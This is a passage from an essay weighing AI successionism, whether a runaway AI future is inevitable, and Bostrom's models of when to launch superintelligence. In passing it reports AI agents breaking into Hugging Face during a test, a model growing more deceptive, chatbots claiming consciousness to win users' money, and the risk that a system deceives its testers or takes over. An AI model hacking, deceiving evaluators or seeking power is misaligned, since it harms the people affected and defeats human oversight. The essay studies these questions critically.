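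Elon Musk seems to have taken both sides of this question. Scott Alexander (2024) writes in *Should The Future Be Human?* that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" at a party in 2015 for preferring humans to digital life, and Musk agreed that he was pro-human. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", Altman's phrase from *The Merge*. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this as support for replacement. Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to people afterwards.

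### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

Even if the first premise is true, the successors could still feel nothing. If the material of a mind does not matter, something else must make it conscious, perhaps the way its parts work together, and a very capable machine might lack that. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips, even if it succeeds, applies to machines that copy the workings of a brain, which is not how companies are building strong AGI.

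Alexander suggests that consciousness may be a basic feature of processing information, in which case any machine clever enough to outcompete people would have it, or it may belong to only a few of the many useful ways to process information. He adds that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI has nothing like them. This is weak evidence that existing AI lacks consciousness, since a feature that accompanies consciousness in people may not be necessary for it elsewhere. But if only a few ways of processing information are conscious, a civilisation of brilliant machines might contain no pleasure, no curiosity and nobody to benefit from its achievements.

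The researcher at the New York symposium avoided this problem by pointing to the human writing in AI's training data. But libraries also preserve human writing, and few people would say that humanity had survived if only its libraries were left.

Asking the machines what they experience would reveal little. A model that has learned from human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. Kulveit points out that companies often instruct their AI to deny being conscious, while some chatbot characters attract attention and money from users by claiming to be conscious.

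A gambler might still favour replacement. Let humanity's future be worth 1, and suppose the successors' future would be worth 10 if they were conscious and 0 if they weren't, with an even chance of each. Immediate replacement has an expected value of 5, which is much more than 1. But if people could find out first, they would hand over only to conscious machines and otherwise keep going themselves, for an expected value of

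0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay loses less than about 9% of the future's value. This assumes that science can answer the question, but Schwitzgebel doubts it will do so soon. If it never could, waiting would gain nothing and the gamble would look good again, at least to someone willing to risk everyone's life on the basis of expected value, though most people would not accept such a bet on a stranger's behalf.

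### Would their lives be worth more?

The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 objection to maximising happiness bears on the second premise. He imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more happiness out of every resource than people do that a strict maximiser of happiness would give it everything and sacrifice people to it. Shiller's artificial creatures resemble utility monsters, since people would give up the Earth to creatures that would enjoy it more. Anyone who finds Nozick's example absurd has a reason to doubt that superior enjoyment gives a creature a right to take what others need.

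The premise is also only that machine minds *could* have better lives. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some succession might one day be desirable, then treat the kinds likely to happen by default as good too. Faggella's conditions help with the first half of this complaint but not the second, because nobody knows how to make sure an AI meets them.

Yudkowsky argued in *Value Is Fragile* (2009) that replacement would be bad by default, because human values have many parts and a future could lose nearly all its worth if it lacked just one. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. Humans evolved curiosity, friendship and humour for reasons to do with the lives of apes, and AI training is not guaranteed to produce them. Alexander makes a similar point about art.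 Any machine with a goal would find physics useful, but music seems to be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and a system under heavy pressure to pursue one goal might lose anything like it.

Language models weaken this argument somewhat. Yudkowsky wrote before companies trained AI on billions of pages of human writing, and today's models can discuss friendship or boredom in great detail. But a model can describe a value without acting on it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking into a company's computers is wrong.

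In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano asked which AI systems, if any, people could reasonably hand the world to even though the systems did not share human aims. An AI might deserve moral concern and still be a bad choice to run the universe. Minds that had evolved much as people did might be candidates. The answer matters because, if some unaligned machines would make good successors, people who failed at alignment could build one of those and save much of what they cared about. But Christiano warned against relying on sympathy to choose, since developers could easily make a machine that people felt sorry for.

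Some successionists expect AI to become morally better than people as it becomes more intelligent. This hope has some basis, since knowledge has helped people abandon cruel practices, for instance by showing that illness is not a punishment for sin. Yet a better understanding of other people's feelings also helps a torturer. Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal would explain why. The record of 2026 also gives the hope little support, as GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult work but more deceptive. This is one model from one company, and better training might produce a system that is both more intelligent and more honest. In that case, the moral improvement would come from how its developers trained it rather than from its greater intelligence.

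People would also need some way to tell whether an AI is morally superior. Kulveit warns against mistaking persuasiveness for moral progress. Some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o became emotionally dependent on the characters it played, gave them resources and campaigned for AI rights, although hardly anyone would want GPT-4o to run the world. A superintelligence could presumably argue far more persuasively that it should be given power, whether or not it deserved it.

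### Is loyalty to humanity a prejudice?

Page's word "specieist" is a version of "speciesism", a term the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer compared the neglect of animals' interests to racism. He argued that if a pig and a person feel the same amount of pain, the pain is equally bad, and the pig's species does not justify ignoring it. Successionists apply the same reasoning to machines.

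The AI researcher Nina Panickssery accepts much of this and still opposes replacement. She agrees that a definition of moral value that required flesh would be hard to justify. She objects because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not let anyone kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for people who were smarter, kinder and happier, and she sees no reason to treat humanity differently. She does not object to gradual change like the evolution of apes into people, in which each generation came from the one before. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which apes bred llamas for meat, until the llamas grew clever and good, peacefully sterilised the apes and took over.

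Panickssery's argument needs a limit, because racists also say that they prefer their own kind. Family life suggests that people may use what is theirs to favour those close to them, but may not violate anyone's rights. A father may spend his money on his own daughter's education and ignore a more talented child across town, but he may not steal the other child's books. Declining to build a successor violates nobody's rights, because the successor does not yet exist. Enslaving conscious machines that did exist would violate their rights, and loyalty to humanity could not excuse it.

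Machines could also be partial to their own kind and prefer a world of machines. The same limit would apply to them, so they could use their own resources to favour one another, but their loyalty would not entitle them to use ours.

A stronger reply to Panickssery is that loyalty doesn't have to follow biology. Parents love adopted children as their own, and people may come to love machines, perhaps with good reason. If they did, her preference would no longer count against those machines. But their love would not count in favour of replacement, because people who adopt a child usually still want to keep the rest of their family.

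Alexander doubts that loyalty is the issue. He asks whether Native Americans were racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, and finds that a very strange use of the word. People can object to extermination by appealing to rights to life, liberty and property, which do not depend on species. Samuel's article for Vox denies that there is a cosmic point of view from which humanity could be worth less. Value is always value to someone, she writes, and "we're valuable to us". Her argument answers Faggella's talk of cosmic questions, but it would not settle a dispute with machines that were equally valuable to themselves. Rights are more useful in such a dispute because both sides could claim them.

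### Dying out and being gone

In *Human Extinction* (2024), Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as dying differs from being dead. On one view, which Torres largely accepts, extinction is bad only if the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. On another, humanity's absence would be a further loss even if the process harmed nobody. A third group, which includes the philosopher David Benatar, thinks a world without people would be better, although Benatar rejects killing as a way to bring it about.

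Parfit gave the best-known example of how extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths themselves. He compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8 billion people and the second about 80 million more. Many people would say the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the second would prevent all later generations from living.

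If human extinction would be terrible mainly because the future would lose happiness and discovery, then machines that were happy and made discoveries could make up for much of that loss. People who consider extinction the greatest possible disaster may therefore be the most tempted by successionism. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, which would include an AI. By that definition, an AI could kill every human being without making humanity extinct. Two people who both say they want to prevent human extinction may therefore have opposite opinions about such an event.

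If the end of humanity is bad only because of how it happens, the successors' merits are irrelevant. They don't excuse the killing, and on this view there is no later loss for them to make up for. Others think the loss would also include particular things, such as languages, jokes and the memory of the dead. It is doubtful that anyone would still find the jokes funny, even if machines preserved records of all these things.

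| | Only the process matters | Humanity's absence is a further loss |
|---|---|---|
| Violent replacement | Terrible, however good the successors | Terrible, though good successors might reduce the later loss |
| Voluntary childlessness | Not bad if nobody suffers or is coerced | Bad, unless successors carry on what mattered |
| Coexistence that ends in human decline | Depends on what causes the decline | Depends on the cause and on the successors |

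### Three ways people could disappear

To test whether violent replacement would be acceptable, Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than people and have hopes and dreams of their own. If people could defeat them with a clever trick, he thinks even Page would want to use it. He adds that aliens who plan to exterminate humanity are "not as superior to us as they think". This is a problem for successionists, because a machine with better morals is less likely to take the world by force, so violence would be evidence that it was the wrong successor.

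A strict maximiser of happiness could reply that even a crime may leave the world better off, but the same reasoning would permit a hospital to kill an unhappy patient to create a happier one. Shiller's argument avoids this because it applies only if existing people lose little.

Voluntary childlessness is much harder to condemn. Suppose AI companions are so charming that people stop forming couples, and everyone lives out a long and pleasant life. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1967 that nobody has a duty to have children for the sake of the children's happiness, so on his view there would be nothing to object to. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that, for a utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But by his standard, refusing in order to make way for happier machines might not be a crime, since total happiness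 would rise.

Such an extinction would take centuries. If women had an average of 1.4 children, rather than the 2.1 needed to keep the population steady, each generation would be two-thirds the size of the last. Eight billion people would dwindle to one million after about 22 generations, or nearly 700 years. No one would have chosen the end of humanity, even though every couple had chosen freely about their own family. Some groups would probably continue to have large families. The Amish in North America, who avoid much modern technology, double in number about every 20 years. Extinction through free choice alone is therefore unlikely. If the last communities with children also disappeared, there would be reason to ask who had pressured them, or whether the companions had been honest about their makers' aims.

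Torres thinks coexistence would not last, although it seems to avoid the problem by giving both people and superior minds a future. For much the same reasons as Tivy, Torres finds it obvious that people would die out once they were useless to the new rulers. The decline of gorillas supports this prediction. Hardly anyone wishes them harm, but their numbers have fallen as people cleared forests and hunted for meat.

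"Obvious" is too strong, though. People also pay to protect gorillas, and the mountain gorilla population has grown since the 1980s. Machines with access to the Sun's full output could spare the Earth by giving up a far smaller share of their resources than a poor country gives up to spare a forest. But they would still have to care about people at least a little to do so.

Whether a decline in the human population was acceptable would depend on its cause. If machines bought up farmland until people couldn't afford food, the result would resemble violent replacement, even if every sale were legal. If people lived in comfort and gradually lost interest in having children, it would resemble voluntary replacement. A useful test is whether people could have stopped the decline if they had wanted to. People who had lost control in the way *Gradual Disempowerment* describes could not have stopped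 it, so their peaceful disappearance would not show that they had consented.

### Who would have the right to decide?

Many people in AI reject replacement but would accept rule by a benevolent machine. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who did not prefer this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence exists, and feared extinction more. Others are more enthusiastic. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Alexander has written that people should simply ask an AI of godlike intelligence and benevolence to arrange the universe as it sees fit.

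The "if" in that request is met only if somebody has already solved alignment. Handover also differs from succession, because people would still be there to enjoy what the machine arranged. But they would have given up their means of objecting if the machine later decided that better minds should take their place. Anyone who wants a handover without replacement has to trust the machine to keep distinguishing between governing people and replacing them.

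Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with a higher share inside AI companies, but this is an outsider's guess. Amodei rejected a handover around the end of November. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes *Axios* as reporting that AI executives have criticised a common view inside Anthropic that people should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI, and suggests that most of these executives are probably from OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic and has a reason to embarrass it.

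The public does not seem to want replacement. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a survey of just over 2,000 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, and concludes that they do not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Majorities can be wrong about ethics, as they have been about slavery, but consent matters more here than in most moral disputes because the people who object to being replaced are the ones who would disappear. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery.

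He also suggests that people should improve themselves and their institutions first. If a much wiser humanity later chose a successor after long reflection, its decision would deserve more respect than one made by a few companies in a hurry. On Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly described a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation that uses AI to think more clearly. This version of succession is much easier to accept, mainly because it doesn't require replacing anyone.

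### Why the view spreads

Kulveit is mainly interested in why people adopt successionism, whether or not it is true. He starts with the discomfort of many AI developers, who know the arguments that AI could end in disaster, are helping to build it, and want to think of themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad, and extinction is frightening. Successionism relieves this discomfort because, if AI is humanity's rightful heir, its builders are heroes on the right side of history and the future will be good.

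People keep recombining older ideas, such as guilt about the environment, the fight against racism and faith in progress, and the combinations that ease the tension are more likely to spread, so the idea could have emerged without anyone designing it for this purpose. AI may also help spread these combinations, since chatbots that claim to be conscious attract defenders. Kulveit predicts that the pressure will be greatest on people who work closest to AGI. Teslo's estimate for AI companies fits this prediction, but a simpler explanation is that people who already like the idea of superhuman machines are more likely to apply for jobs building them.

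None of this shows that successionism is false, since people may believe something because it comforts them and still be right. Kulveit gives his reasons for thinking the view false in a separate appendix. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in a comment that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that a similar essay could target AI safety. Fear of a catastrophe can also make people feel heroic. Another reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* summarised Ngo's complaint as a concern about escalating "memetic warfare" between the two camps. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about the spread of ideas about doom.

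His account is more useful as a warning against judging succession by its popularity. If half of a laboratory's staff would come to believe in succession whether or not it was right, their belief is not evidence for or against it.

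## Is a runaway outcome unavoidable, or a risk worth taking?

Some people accept a runaway outcome because they believe that nobody can prevent it, so refusing to build strong AGI only leaves the job to somebody else. Others believe that AI could save so many lives that a serious risk of catastrophe is worth taking. People can hold either view without thinking that machines would make better use of the future.

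### If one developer stops, will another take over?

According to Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable*, when people ask why anyone should build a technology that might kill everybody, perhaps the most common reply is that AGI is inevitable. Those who give this reply argue that AGI is so useful that someone will build it, and that if responsible developers hold back, less responsible ones will go ahead.

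This reply treats two claims as one. The first, that somebody will eventually build strong AGI, is plausible because chips keep getting cheaper and human brains prove that general intelligence is physically possible. The second, that nobody can delay it or influence who builds it and how, doesn't follow from the first. Once physicists had discovered nuclear fission, some country was probably going to build an atomic bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today, partly because of treaties, inspections and alliances.

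Taken literally, the second claim is false, since OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their models in 2026. But a pause by one company would delay strong AGI only briefly. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it is unclear who leads the race and that any lead is only a few months. If the leader stopped for a year, a rival would overtake it, and strong AGI would arrive only a few months later than it otherwise would.

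Some developers conclude that a careful company should join the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company would create a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careful one a 10% risk. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the average risk falls to 15%. But if the competition makes both companies hurry and adds 6 percentage points to each risk, the average is 21%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

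### Have people held back from valuable technologies before?

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also by AI Impacts, lists geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, as its first example and estimates its value at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Not everyone has held back, however, and in 2022 an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, whose government then announced a ban.

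AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* also covers nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. Britain began its first such trial for Covid in 2021, when vaccines were already in use.

These cases show that people sometimes give up large benefits, but a cooler climate or a faster vaccine trial mostly benefits the public, whereas a company that builds AGI can sell it. Technologies that somebody wanted for private or national advantage are therefore a harder test of whether people will hold back.

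Human cloning is only partly such a test. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many countries soon banned the cloning of babies. A company linked to a UFO religion claimed in 2002 to have cloned a baby but never produced proof, and nobody else has shown that a cloned baby exists. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty probably doesn't fully explain why. But a cloned baby would bring its makers little money or power, so those who held back gave up little.

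The same year, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, which most scientists considered unacceptable. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Although he had broken the rule, no wave of gene-edited babies followed.

Armies have wanted biological weapons. The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban, and anthrax that leaked from one of its military sites in 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Iraq had bombs and missile warheads filled with germs and toxins before the 1991 Gulf War. Even so, most countries have never built such weapons, and no state is known to have used them on a large scale since Japan did in China during the Second World War.

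A ban can therefore limit a technology even when some countries cheat, but with superintelligence one violation could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A secret store of anthrax harms few people until somebody uses it, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals might do its damage soon after somebody built it. The history gives good reason to think people can delay strong AGI and influence who builds it, but much weaker reason to think they can prevent it for ever.

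### Who makes it inevitable?

Aguirre calls the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that predicting AGI makes it more likely. When executives announce that AGI is near, investors fund it, researchers move to the companies building it, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own industry. Other kinds of AI lose money and staff. O'Sullivan concludes that technology leaders who say nobody can stop progress mean that nobody can stop them.

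The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of inevitability gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Such talk can also mislead executives. Borretti's *On Inevitability* argues that treating any outcome as certain distorts people's thinking. An executive who is sure that superintelligence is coming soon will ask how to build it first and well, but not whether to build it. Borretti also points out that people can extend present trends into several incompatible futures, so the trends don't make any one of them inevitable.

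O'Sullivan also says that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-20th century. After the test scores of 2026, those failed predictions are a weak reason to expect another long delay, but his account of how money and attention steer the technology does not depend on them.

However, an outcome can depend entirely on people's choices and still be hard for any one of them to change. Drivers' decisions create a traffic jam, but a single driver can't end it by pulling over. The city could end it by changing the roads or the rules. For the same reason, a company has a better excuse than a government for treating a runaway outcome as inevitable, and the American and Chinese governments acting together would have a very poor one.

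### What would waiting cost?

Even if people can delay superintelligence, delaying it may not be in their interest. Bostrom thinks developing it is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics of AI companies make. Refusing the operation is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing.

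He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence could extend the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

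Life expectancy is an average, so it can rise even if most people die sooner. A drug that killed 97 people in every 100 and gave the other three 1,400 years would raise it from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would want a government to give it to the whole population.

The choice is also rarely between now and never, because safety research during a delay could reduce the risk. Here is an example with invented numbers. AI gives everyone 1,000 more years if it goes well and kills everyone at once if it goes badly. Launching now carries a 20% risk, so it yields 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 expected years. Waiting ten years halves the risk, and 90% of people survive the wait. It yields

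0.9 × (10 + 0.9 × 1,000) = 819

expected years, so waiting is slightly better. (This leaves out the years lived by people who die during the wait, which add less than one year to the average.) If only 85% survived, waiting would yield about 774 years, and launching now would be better. Other changes can also reverse the answer.

| Risk now | Risk after ten years | People who survive the wait | Further years if AI goes well | Expected years: launch now | Expected years: wait |
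|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 90% | 1,000 | 800 | 819 |
| 20% | 10% | 85% | 1,000 | 800 | 774 |
| 20% | 15% | 90% | 1,000 | 800 | 774 |
| 10% | 5% | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 864 |
| 50% | 25% | 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 684 |
| 20% | 10% | 90% | 60 | 48 | 58 |

### How long should people wait?

Bostrom derives a formula for the best delay. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe now, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. Expected years of life are highest if the launch comes after

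(1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. With Bostrom's death rates, 1/40 before and 1/1,400 after, the formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk is now 20% | Best delay if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | none |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
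| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best delay is longest when the risk is high and safety research makes steady but unspectacular progress. If the research is very slow, people gain little by waiting for it, and if it is very fast, they don't have to wait long.

But the formula probably overstates the loss of life from a short delay. A death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, gives an average remaining life of 40 years, but only 78% of people would survive a ten-year wait. In reality most people die old. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so roughly 92% would survive ten years. In the example above, waiting yields about 709 expected years with 78% survival and 837 with 92%, so changing only the death rate changes whether waiting is better. By Bostrom's formula, a risk of 20% that halves every ten years makes it best to launch now with his death rate,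 but to wait roughly a decade with the actual one.

Bostrom adds other considerations in later versions of the model. People who care less about the distant future should generally wait longer, because most of the years they stand to gain are far away. People who expect life after superintelligence to be much better should wait less. Allowing for caution also lengthens the delay, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. A treatment for ageing that did not need superintelligence could lengthen it much more. Bostrom suggests that if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. Narrower AI could perhaps help to find such a treatment.

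The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help with their work. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before launching it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan assumes that a system does no harm while it waits for launch, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any wide launch. The plan also assumes that a company only months ahead of its rivals would pause when it stood to profit most.

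Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, move research into military projects, or allow chips and algorithms to keep improving, so that progress is dangerously fast when it resumes. He denies that his models alone support any particular policy. But one critic in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote its surgery comparison to argue for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral standpoint all things considered.

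### Do future generations settle the question?

That standpoint counts only people who are alive now. In a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to consider the risk to humanity's whole future but left it for later work. Including that risk changes the answer. By a conservative estimate he made in 2013, 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction by one in ten million, it would save a billion future lives on average.

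Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that this case for delay is less impartial than it looks. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation, whereas AI that killed or displaced everyone could go on to build its own. To count that future as lost, supporters of delay have to assume that an AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one. Barnett thinks most of them assume this without argument, because they favour their own species. He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but says the same people also stand to gain from faster medical progress. He therefore thinks that anyone who puts the risk below about 15% has a selfish reason to speed AI up.

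Barnett has found a real gap in the usual argument, but filling it requires an estimate of how much the machines' future would be worth, and nobody has a reliable one. The resulting calculation is a poor guide to policy because, with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, tiny differences in this estimate would reverse the result. Suppose a ten-year delay cut the risk of an AI takeover by 10 percentage points. If AI's future were worth 1% less than humanity's, the benefit would outweigh the lives lost to the delay thousands of times over. If it were worth 1% more, the takeover would be the better outcome by the same calculation.

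Irreversibility is a more dependable reason for caution, because people who wait can still launch a superintelligence later but may be unable to take it back once they do. Waiting also gives them time to learn. In one of Bostrom's models, developers do better by testing the system repeatedly, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it fails, than by fixing any launch date in advance. But Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that such tests are useless if the system is able and inclined to deceive its testers, which is partly what the tests are meant to find out.

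Delay also does irreversible harm, because people who die in the meantime can't benefit from a later launch. Bostrom also worries that a pause could become a permanent ban. But such a ban, unlike extinction, would be reversible.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping the gap in an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance that everyone in the car will die. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but the driver does ask first. Häggström complains that Sam Altman has asked almost none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking.

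Scientists have made such a decision for everyone before. In 1945 the physicists of the Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb after considering whether it might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely, but a 1946 report by three of them still called for more work on the question. The atmosphere could not have ignited, but their calculations had not made them certain of that.

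The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI, since AI might also save people from other dangers. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying it to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49%.

Doctors normally need a patient's informed consent before they operate, but requiring consent from everyone on the planet would let one person block any large project. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström proposes consent from a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all.

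This omission weakens the surgery comparison. A dying patient may accept a dangerous operation because the risk is to her own life. Launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once, including healthy people and people who had refused. Bostrom could rightly answer that sick people have not consented to a delay either. But regulators already make patients wait for new drugs until trials show they are reasonably safe, and most people accept this even though some patients die waiting.

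A majority vote would still leave a conflict between generations. In the example with 1,000 years, suppose an 80-year-old has a 50% chance of surviving a ten-year wait. She can expect 455 years if the launch is delayed and 800 if it happens now. A 20-year-old with a 99% chance of surviving the wait can expect about 901 years with the delay. Bostrom therefore expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain most from an early launch, and says that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay. However, an old woman may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake.

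The people who decide whether to launch an AGI may also have different interests from everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Better safety techniques might therefore not always make the world safer, because they could lower the risk enough that such people would be willing to launch.

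### What do the public and AI researchers want?

In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported almost the same share, 63%, in February, so most Americans already held this view before the summer's hacking incidents.

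In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. This fits Bostrom's point that young people have less to gain from haste, although they may just be more worried about finding work.

People who want slower AI development do not necessarily want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. In June the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered.

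Questions about superhuman AI get more cautious answers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop it, either ever or until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, which is a reason to read the poll's wording carefully. Its analysis also found that a majority expected somebody to develop superhuman AI anyway (Future of Life Institute, 2025), so some respondents evidently expected it and still wanted to delay or prevent it.

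AI researchers are more divided about speed. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, five times the risk Aaronson would accept. But respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Their answers are now three years old, and the events of 2026 may have changed many minds.

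The public polls cover only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population, so they can't establish the worldwide consent that Häggström wants. Their questions about speed and regulation also don't measure how people would weigh a 20% risk of death against 1,000 more years of life. Häggström guesses that the average person, if offered a chance of living to 1,000 in return for even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would most likely dismiss the offer as crazy.
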